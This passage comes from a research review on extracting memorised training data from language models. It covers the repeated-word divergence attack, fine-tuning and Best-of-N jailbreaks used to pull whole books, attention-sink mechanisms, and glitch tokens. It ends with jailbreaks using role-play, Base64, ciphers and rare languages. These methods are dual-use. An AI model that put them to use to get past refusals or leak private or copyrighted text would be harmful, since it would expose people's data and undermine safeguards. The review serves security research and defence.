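Nasr and colleagues showed how this can happen by comparing the two kinds of memorisation on 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. The model reproduced 5,010 of them in the standard test, which prompts it with the true opening of each sequence, and 2,417 when given random Wikipedia prompts. The two groups shared 1,799 sequences. Even after several hundred billion tokens of output, the random prompts missed nearly two-thirds of what the standard test found, but they also produced 618 sequences that the standard test missed.

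The standard test can also fail because it was designed for a different kind of model. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. When an earlier comparison tested such models by giving them only the opening of a passage, they leaked less personal information than conventional models of similar size.

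Wang and Asokan always revealed 50 tokens of a 100-token passage but varied their position. When they showed the model both ends of a passage and hid the middle, they extracted up to three times as many exact copies as when they showed only the opening. They also simulated an attacker who has obtained emails with the personal details blacked out. Asking the models to fill in only those details recovered between 2.5 and 4.5 times as many as the standard test, although the attacker also had far more of the surrounding text. Because the models had been fine-tuned on the test data to ensure there was something to extract, the results are weak evidence of how much a deployed diffusion model leaks, but they do show that a reassuring comparison between two kinds of model can depend on which part of the text the tester hides.

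### Fine-tuning as a second route

The instruct model used in the ChatGPT retest is a different model from the chat model, so its success does not strictly prove that the chat model could have completed the same openings. Nasr and colleagues largely answered this objection in 2025 by fine-tuning the chat model to continue text. They then gave it the openings of memorised passages that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases.

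They also repeated the test with random five-token prompts, using two sets of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. One set contained random documents from the Pile, and the other contained passages that the repeated-word attack had extracted. The table shows the percentage of output tokens that belonged to a copied sequence, excluding text from the fine-tuning examples.

| Model | Chat model as released | Fine-tuned on random documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages | Related model without chat training |
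|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% (instruct model) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% (base model) |

The results for LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, are especially useful because they include a true base model. In this test, the base model copied 4.11% of its output, while the released chat version copied nothing. Fine-tuning the chat version restored only about a third of the base model's rate. An auditor who tested the chat version as released would therefore have found no copying, and even one who fine-tuned it would have underestimated how much memorised text the base model could release.

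The rates also don't measure how much text a model has memorised. GPT-3.5 copied four times as much text after fine-tuning on extracted passages as after fine-tuning on random documents, although it had presumably memorised about the same amount in both cases. The extracted passages probably trained it to reproduce memorised text. Fine-tuning cost only about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, but the researchers needed special access to fine-tune GPT-4.

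Fine-tuning can also expose memorised text, even when the task seems harmless. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. In one experiment, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then gave them summaries of books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books, including unbroken copies of more than 460 words, although the prompts contained no passages from the books.

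Those percentages come from a lenient measure. Liu and colleagues generated 100 attempts for every excerpt and counted a word of the book as recovered if it fell within any match of at least five words. They first removed phrases already in the summary, but many five-word matches are common English phrases. GPT-4o scored about 7% on average even without fine-tuning, and in the experiments across authors, about three-quarters of the recovered words were in matches of only five to nine words. Some results hold under a much stricter standard. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of more than 50 words.

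One experiment tested whether fine-tuning had taught the models to write like novelists, so that they then happened on the right words. It replaced Murakami's novels with either Virginia Woolf's, which the models had almost certainly seen in pre-training, or machine-written stories, which they had not. After fine-tuning on Woolf, the models reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as they had after Murakami, but they reproduced very little after the machine-written stories. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on familiar text restores a model's access to text it has already memorised.

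Liu and colleagues also ran a test much like the ChatGPT retest on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, whose base and instruction-trained versions are both public. By their measure, the base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Instruction training reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The ChatGPT retest, by a different team on an older model, had found the same pattern but had no true base model for comparison.

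### Models that diverge without copying

The repeated-word prompt was a poor test for most other models. Among the twelve open models in the 2025 paper, Pythia 1.4B diverged in 85% of runs and OPT 1.3B in 32%, but the text that came after divergence was almost never memorised. Nasr and colleagues found copied text in less than 0.05% of cases for two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for the largest LLaMA model.

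These open models had memorised plenty of text. When they were prompted with five tokens of ordinary web text, about 0.5% of the Pythia models' output and 0.8% of LLaMA's was copied. The same kind of prompt failed on ChatGPT, while the repeated word worked on ChatGPT but barely at all on the open models. A red team that relied on only one of these attacks would have missed memorised text in some of the models.

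Gemini 1.5 Pro was closer to the open models. Although it diverged in 44% of runs, only 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent text were copied, and they came from 23 documents. The queries cost $113, or about $5 per document. The leak was small, but that is weak evidence about how much Gemini had memorised, because a model can hold a great deal of text that this prompt does not release, as LLaMA did.

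ChatGPT was therefore unusual in how much memorised text it released when it diverged. A developer that measured only how often its model abandoned the repetitive task would learn little about the risk to privacy.

### Asking for a book outright

A later study found that sensible requests for memorised text can work on commercial chat models, although the earlier evidence might suggest otherwise. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Their basic method was to give a model the start of a book and ask for the rest.

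The researchers first gave the model part of the book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and instructed it to continue the text exactly as in the original. If the reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60% of the words they had held back, they moved to a second phase. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it returned a refusal or an end-of-book message, or the budget ran out.

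Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the first instruction without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak called Best-of-N. It makes random changes to the text of the instruction, such as swapping capitals or replacing "s" with "$", until one version works. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts.

Their measure of success was far stricter than the five-word matches used by Liu and colleagues. A program found exact matches between the output and the book, joined those separated by no more than two words, and discarded any block shorter than 20 words. It then joined nearby blocks across gaps of up to ten words and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. The score, near-verbatim recall, is the number of words in those blocks divided by the length of the book. It can be too low, because copied passages that appear in the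 wrong order may not count, but it is unlikely to be too high.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

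Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of two books in the public domain. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed in the first phase, which makes it very unlikely that the models produced the other books by guessing how a novel continues.

Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, so the headline figures are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues had also mainly chosen books that another model had memorised heavily, according to an earlier study. They tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table cannot be used to rank the four models by how much they memorised or how well they resist extraction.

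This study is evidence that intuitive prompts can also extract memorised text. A request to continue a famous book word for word is exactly what a person would try, and it worked undisguised on two major products. Even the scrambled instructions were intuitive, as a request in Morse code is. The failure of natural prompts on GPT-3.5 reflected that model and how OpenAI had trained it, and testers could not assume that such prompts would fail on other models.

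Small changes in a sensible request still affected how much text the researchers recovered. GPT-4.1 always refused to continue eventually, and for the Harry Potter book it stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers then restarted at each chapter and, after a refusal, waited and sent the same request again. GPT-4.1 sometimes complied the second time, which let them recover more of the text.

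## Studies inside the model: why repetition makes it diverge

In 2023 the researchers who discovered the attack looked for clues to why a model would stop repeating a word. They studied gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI published that model's output probabilities but not the chat model's. After the instruct model had written a single-token word about 250 times, the probability of another repeat dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. These figures are medians over 40 choices of word.

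The researchers who discovered the divergence guessed that a long run of one token acts like an end-of-document token. Developers often join several unrelated documents into one training example, with this special token between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before it. Users who could type the token might make the model ignore its instructions and write as if starting a new document, but OpenAI's interface does not accept it.

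The researchers who discovered the attack tested whether repetition makes a model act as if it were starting a new text. They used LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges, and compared part of its internal signal at each repeated word with the signal at the special token that opens every text. The two became steadily more alike as the word repeated, which did not happen with ordinary text. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but LLaMA 7B did not print training data when it diverged, so the resemblance cannot fully explain the leak.

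### Attention and the first token

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second processes each token separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

In the attention part, the model computes three shorter lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token it can use to give each one a score s_j. It then turns the scores into weights, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_m), where the sum runs over those same tokens. The output is Σ a_j v_j, the weighted average of the values v_j. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

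A head's attention weights for each token always add up to 1, so the head must attend to something. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's weight on itself is always 1.

Models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first token, whatever it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that outside the outermost layers, tokens in the second half of a text directed 56% of their attention to it on average. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It seems to be a harmless place for a head to direct its attention when no other token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue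 that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much.

Models come to depend on this arrangement. Some software saves memory by discarding the oldest tokens of a long text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how a standard measure of prediction error jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are gone, and how keeping just four of them prevents this.

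### How repeated tokens get the same mark

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the failure in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 and began by examining how it recognises the first token in its input.

In LLaMA 2's first layer, attention heads tend to give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so its attention output contains only its own value. This marks its internal state clearly enough for a single neuron to distinguish first tokens from later ones. In the next layer, two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the state. Later layers then attend heavily to the first token, making it an attention sink.

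The mark depends on what a token has attended to, rather than on its position. If a text consists of one token repeated many times, every copy has the same value v, so the average Σ a_j v is v, whatever the attention weights a_j are. Each copy therefore has the same attention output as a token that is alone. It gets the mark, the same two neurons enlarge its state, and later layers give many tokens the kind of attention that normally goes to one.

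A comment on *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the first layer to an employee who has to work out whether he is the only person in a bar, using a method that fails when everyone else there looks just like him.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, independently tested much the same idea on five open models. In ordinary text, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B. It rose in all five models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's position code did little to weaken its sink.

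The researchers then gave the models sequences of 64 identical tokens with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2, the internal state grew very large at every position. When they inserted one different token, only the positions up to that token showed the effect. Two other models behaved similarly, but the effect was weaker in Mistral and a small Pythia model and depended more on which tokens they used.

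### Diluting the rest of the prompt

Real prompts always contain something besides the repeated word, such as the template and the instruction, and even a single different token can matter. When Kiya and colleagues put one in front of 63 identical tokens, Llama 3.2 enlarged the state of the first token, and the copies after it looked fairly normal. An attacker therefore needs enough copies to outweigh whatever comes first.

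Yona and colleagues proved that when a fixed prefix is followed by n copies of a token, the model's internal state at the last copy converges, as n grows without bound, to its state for a text containing only that token. With very many copies, the model therefore cannot distinguish the last one from a lone token. The theorem extends work by Barbero, Banino and colleagues, who proved in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that certain different inputs can produce final states that are arbitrarily close together. A model cannot respond differently to two such inputs, which causes errors in tasks like counting and copying.

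The reasoning is simplest for a single layer. Let p be the share of attention that goes from the last copy of x to the prefix. The other 1 − p goes to copies of x, which all have the value v. The output is p times an average of the prefix values, plus (1 − p) times v. For a lone x the output is v, so the difference between the two outputs shrinks in proportion to p.

If all tokens have equal attention scores, a prefix of k tokens followed by n repeats gets a share p = k/(k + n) of the attention. A 10-token prefix gets about 2% after 500 repeats and about 0.2% after 5,000.

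Scores are rarely equal, and LLaMA 2's first-layer heads give more weight to tokens that differ from the current one. If each of the 10 prefix tokens gets 20 times the weight of a copy, together they still receive 200/(200 + 500), or 29%, of the attention after 500 repeats. Their share falls to 2% only after 10,000 repeats. Any given model has a limit on how uneven the weights can be, so p still falls towards zero. Uneven weights would also explain how one token could protect the 63 after it, since an equal share would have given it less than 2% of the attention.

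A similar argument applies to models with more layers. Each layer can magnify a small difference by at most a fixed factor, so the difference still vanishes as the number of repeats grows. The theorem does not specify how many repeats this takes, and a model's input length is limited. To check whether it happens within a practical number of repeats, Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 a short prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The first attention layer's output was close to its output for the same word alone.

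The theorem also suggests why the discoverers had no success with words longer than one token. When a two-token word is repeated, two different values alternate, and their average matches neither. The theorem does not explain how Dropbox later made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge with thousands of copies of two-token phrases. Some pairs of tokens may be similar enough to set off the same circuit, or the prompts may have worked another way.

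### Switching off the neurons

To test whether the suspected neurons caused the unusually large internal states, Yona and colleagues set those neurons' output to zero and ran LLaMA 2 on words repeated 1,200 times. The states shrank considerably, both for the repeated words and for the normal first token. The same happened in three other models.

They then designed a patch that preserves the normal sink. It records the activity of a sink-producing neuron at the second token of a prompt, where there should be no sink, and copies that value to every later token. The first token keeps its own value. The table shows how many repeats it took to create a sink in each model, and how much the patch changed the model's scores on five standard benchmarks.

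| Model | Repeats needed | Neurons identified | Change in benchmark scores, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA 2, but Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five benchmarks, so the patch may slightly impair that model. The evidence that the patch stops divergence is weaker than the evidence that it does little harm, because they illustrate the repair with examples and give no success rate over many prompts.

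Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not activate the circuit or create a sink in LLaMA 2. The theorem covers every token as the number of repetitions approaches infinity, so these words may need more repetitions, but Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved.

### The same circuit without repetition

A filter that blocks repeated tokens does not change the model's neurons or first layer. By examining individual attention heads, Yona and colleagues found other inputs that have the same effect as repetition. For many tokens in LLaMA 2, a single head is enough to produce the difference between a first token and a later one. The head responsible varies by token, so the vocabulary can be divided into groups by head.

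Each head attends to tokens that differ from the current one, but it works poorly when all the tokens belong to the head's own group. Short inputs with no repeated tokens, all drawn from one group, produced internal states far larger than normal. Such an input looks to a person like a few unrelated words or fragments, and it would pass a filter that checks only for repetition.

Yona and colleagues showed that these inputs trigger the same circuit, but they did not measure how often the inputs make a model release training data. Their results therefore don't establish that the inputs do the same harm.

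### Uncertainty before memorised text

A second line of research starts from the model's output probabilities. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model 500 prompts asking it to repeat different tokens. It diverged from the repetition in 78% of cases. Most of the divergent text was meaningless, but after 50 copies of the euro sign the model recited "The Lord is my shepherd". A sustained spike in entropy came just before the recitation.

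Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. If p_u is the probability the model gives to token u, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_u log₂ p_u, summed over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain, 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 3 bits when it is split evenly among eight.

Ko and colleagues reasoned that if high uncertainty comes before memorised text, prompts that create uncertainty should extract more of that text. They wrote a program that starts with a short string of tokens and replaces tokens to raise the average entropy across the string. At each of up to 200 steps, it uses the model's gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input would affect the result) to pick promising substitutions, then tests 256 candidate strings and keeps the best. The program does not use the training data or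 target a particular passage.

The table compares the results with those of simpler prompts on three base models. Each figure is the percentage of 500 outputs that contained at least 50 tokens in a row copied from public training datasets.

| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | LLaMA 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
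| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Tokens chosen to raise entropy | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Raising the entropy produced about twice the rate that random tokens did on the two larger models, and five times the rate on OLMo. Random tokens still worked surprisingly well on LLaMA 2, given that they require no knowledge of the model and almost no effort.

The advantage largely disappeared on the chat version of LLaMA 2, where random and entropy-guided prompts both succeeded 1.2% of the time. Ko and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model on questions paired with wrong answers, to weaken its alignment and confuse it. This raised the rate to 2.4% for random prompts and 3.0% for guided ones, a difference of about three outputs in 500. Most of the improvement on this model came from fine-tuning.

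### Does uncertainty cause the leak?

Ko and colleagues argue that sustained high entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of extraction. They have little evidence from the repeated-word prompt. Its success rate of 0.2% is one output in 500, so the entropy spike before memorised text may be based on a single clear case.

The reported averages come from other attacks. With random tokens, entropy was 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of outputs without one. This is about the difference between choosing among 100 equally likely tokens and choosing among 69. The gap was much larger for a fine-tuned model prompted with Wikipedia text, at 7.21 bits compared with 3.81. But these comparisons use different points in the output, and uncertainty could vary with position for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

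The uncertainty also may not have to last. When the program maximised entropy only at the end of the string, it extracted slightly more from LLaMA 1 (16.4%), somewhat less from LLaMA 2 (18.4%) and much less from OLMo (2.4%).

High entropy may be a sign that the model is starting a new document, rather than the cause of the leak. Almost anything can come at the start of a document, so a model that has stopped following its instructions should be uncertain about its next few tokens. If it then produces the opening of a memorised passage, it can continue from memory. This would connect the entropy results with the discoverers' guess about the end-of-document marker, but neither study tested the connection.

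### From divergence to leaked text

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how attention sinks lead to leaked training data. They give good evidence for most of the steps by which repetition disrupts attention, but their account does not predict whether the model will then produce nonsense, fluent new text or a memorised passage.

The paper's main example of a leak is weak evidence. The researchers asked Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, to repeat "as" 50 times, and it produced a short explanation of 3D printing. They describe this as a rephrasing of a web page in the training data. Both texts say that software slices a digital model into layers, but almost any introduction to the subject would say the same. The example would not count as memorised under the 50-token rule. Pythia was also not among the four models in the paper's table, all of which needed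 far more than 50 repeats, so the sink circuit may not have been involved.

The researchers who discovered the attack suspected instead that ChatGPT leaked so much because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times, which increases memorisation. They found that models trained for more passes over their data released more of it. This could explain how much text ChatGPT had memorised, but not why open models that had also memorised plenty of text released almost none of it when they diverged.

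All the detailed evidence about neurons and entropy comes from open models, and how much carries over to closed ones is uncertain. Even among open models, Yona and colleagues found that the first layer's behaviour was unique to LLaMA 2. GPT-2 creates its sink differently. It adds a separate position code to each token, so identical words at different positions do not have identical values, and the convergence theorem does not apply. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position's code with the second's, attention to the first token fell from 56% to 2%, whereas erasing the token's own content had almost no effect. They conclude that sinks have no single universal mechanism.

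Researchers also disagree about how closely enlarged states and sinks are connected. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the first token's state has grown, and treats them as a consequence of that growth. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing where the model rescales its internal states, and concluded that they occur together largely because of how developers build current models. Some newer designs let an attention head output nothing, which removes one reason to have a sink. Models with these designs might resist the repeated-word prompt, but they would need to be tested separately.

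Not every failure with repeated words involves attention sinks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list of ten copies. Three gave the wrong number. Attention over the list looked normal, and a simple statistical tool could read the correct count from the models' internal states. In each case, neurons in a late layer had replaced the correct count with a wrong answer. A tester who assumed that sinks caused all repetition failures would look in the wrong part of these models.

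### Using a known cause to find new inputs

Knowing the cause helped researchers find inputs that intuition would probably have missed. Nobody would guess from a list of unrelated word fragments that they share a head in LLaMA 2, and the strings that raise entropy look equally arbitrary. In both cases the researchers needed access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models and an outside red team usually lacks.

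Yona and colleagues started with a failure that someone else had found by accident, traced its cause and then looked for other ways to trigger it. This approach is useful for checking whether a repair is complete, and a developer that had used it could have predicted that blocking repeated tokens would not be enough. It would not have revealed the original flaw to someone who had never heard of the repeated-word prompt. That prompt also inspired Ko and colleagues' method, but their search needs no repetition or known exploit, so it has a better chance of finding flaws that nobody has described.

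If a repeated word and a string of different tokens from one group both work by creating false first tokens, they exploit a single vulnerability, even though they look like separate discoveries.

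## Experiments with other unusual inputs

Researchers have found many other odd inputs that make language models fail. Most of them contain a request the model should refuse, written in a cipher, a rare language or verse. Only a few kinds are like the repeated-word prompt, which contains no harmful request.

### Tokens the model rarely saw

One of these kinds of input was public five months before anyone noticed the repeated-word prompt. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported strings that ChatGPT could not repeat. They found the strings by accident while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. When they grouped similar embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept turning up. ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and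 "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan".

They then asked one version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they passed to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. About 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so led to stalling, unrelated words or, from GPT-3, insults. The experiment covered each token individually, in one kind of request. Such complete coverage is rarely possible with language model inputs. Testing every pair of tokens would have taken 2.5 billion prompts.

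The cause is how developers build a vocabulary. Before training, a program goes through a large sample of text and repeatedly merges the pieces that most often occur side by side, so any string common enough in the sample gets its own token. The model may then train on different, more carefully filtered text. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, often enough for their usernames to become tokens. If OpenAI later filtered out those comments, the tokens would hardly ever have appeared in training, and the model would have learned almost nothing about them.

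One commenter reproduced the substitutions but not the insults. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched systematically for "glitch tokens", which are tokens that received far too little training. They used a model's weights to pick out likely candidates, then checked whether the model could repeat them. In the models they tested, roughly 0.1–1% of the vocabulary was undertrained in this way, which would be between 100 and 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

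Recent open models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and the models failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of tokens. On 15% to 29% of those tokens, they failed only the counting task. These results don't necessarily mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's.

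Ordinary users can run into such tokens. When Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fort awesome", it described a library of icons. When they asked about "fortawesome", without the space, it described a fort-building game. If a model made the same mistake with a product name or a line of code, the error could spread through a larger system.

Glitch tokens may also weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues put them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, which gave unsafe answers to 23.4% on average. They then replaced the glitch tokens, where they could, with other tokens that spell the same characters, and the rate fell to 6.1%. The text was identical in both conditions, so the tokens must have caused most of the difference. The models' normal rate may not be 6.1%, because the experiment did not include the same requests without the inserted strings. That figure is also close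 to the scoring's margin of error, since the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 7 of 100 sampled answers.

Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that commercial models have the same problem, but those reports seem to describe other failures. The GPT-6 report is about an endless repetition loop, and the prompt that confused Opus 5 consisted of ordinary words.

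### A message that stops short

In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 noticed that it behaved strangely when a message seemed unfinished. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes one version, a short phrase telling Claude to look at something below, followed by a dash and nothing else. Claude responded with text unrelated to anything the user had said. Hruss first suspected that the text came from other people's conversations, but later concluded that Claude was acting like a base model and writing the rest of the user's message. When asked where the text came from, Claude consistently said that the user had sent it. Hruss could also steer the output by naming what was supposed to follow, such as a story or a mathematical proof.

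A row of dashes had a similar effect. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), describes sending punctuation to the model 649 times. Other users had seen replies that began with a colon, as if Claude were finishing somebody's sentence. The behaviour was not reliable. When Pollak tried the unfinished phrase in *What Claude saw below*, Claude replied that nothing had arrived.

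These are probably the recent reports closest to the repeated-word prompt. The input is harmless, and an assistant seems to go back to continuing text, much as OLMo 2 did when Barbero and colleagues gave it an empty user turn. The reports are weaker evidence of a leak, because text that looks like a stranger's prompt could be invented. A reader cannot tell without comparing it with real conversations, just as nobody could tell what ChatGPT had copied until Nasr and colleagues searched for it.

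### Harmful requests in ciphers and rare languages

The other experiments change the form of a request that the model should refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is an especially useful early comparison because it applied many changes to the same requests and included a control. The 32 harmful requests came from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had used such examples in their safety training. The researchers sent the requests in about 30 forms to GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 and labelled every answer by hand. The table shows how often the models gave an on-topic answer for some of these forms.

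| Change to the request | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Request placed among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| ROT13, a simple letter-swapping cipher | 16% | 3% |
| Answer restricted to short words | 22% | 25% |
| Several changes combined | 94% | 81% |

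Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each request counts for about three percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

The role-play result matters most for the claim about intuition. A red team that used only this popular prompt would have found a serious weakness in GPT-4 and none in Claude, but Claude answered nearly half of the same requests when they appeared among unrelated ones. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless control request when it came with a role-play prompt, so its refusals reflected a response to one style of attack.

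Unusually, Wei and colleagues also reported the attacks that failed. Twelve of the 28 they tried on Claude never succeeded, including two controls designed to be weak.

Languages with little text online had a similar effect to ciphers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests with an ordinary translation service. GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of them in English and 53% in Zulu. At least one of four such languages worked for 79% of the requests. *ArtPrompt*, by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), hid only the sensitive word, by drawing it with typed characters. The success rate ranged from 20% of requests for Llama 2 to 78% for GPT-3.5.

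All these results are from models that are now several generations old. Ciphers and rare languages have since become standard tests, and NIST lists both in its description of jailbreaks. A red team in 2026 would be careless not to try a Base64 request, even though one might have surprised a team in early 2023.

### Why safety training does not carry over

Wei and colleagues based their attacks on a theory that safety training fails for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. These match NIST's two groups of manual jailbreaks.

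Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these objectives compete. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin with a cheerful agreement. Training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the agreement. In the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. When Wei and colleagues told the model to begin with "Hello!" instead, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

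The conflict is part of the mathematics of training. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the final stage of training adjusted the model to increase

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(t)].

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the score from a second model that predicts human preferences. The model in training gives the answer probability π, and the model before this stage gave it probability π₀. The β term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text t.

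Without the γ term, an ideally trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the earlier model would refuse only once in 1,000 times after an agreeable opening. Refusing would then have to score β × ln 999, or about 6.9β, higher than complying for the two to be equally likely. A prompt that makes refusal improbable under the earlier model can therefore cancel a large safety reward.

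Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training is larger than safety training and includes far more kinds of text, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not cover. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64, but its safety examples probably included no text that unnatural. It could therefore interpret a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

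A more capable model may be easier to attack, and a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 gives some support for this. GPT-3.5 could not make sense of most Base64 requests, so 91% of its answers were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. Testers should therefore repeat old attacks on new models, including attacks that failed on earlier models.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the theory is indirect because they could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the theory a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail is insufficiently understood.

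*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea, proposing that attacks a model can resist separately may succeed together because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. The 2023 results offer mixed support. Combining an agreeable opening, a ban on typical refusal phrases and Base64 succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 22%, 25% and 34% for the three separately. If those separate successes were independent, at least one attack would have worked on about 61% of requests, so the combination was no better than trying each in turn. For Claude, the combination succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 48% expected under the same assumption.

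### Past tense, verse and drunken texting

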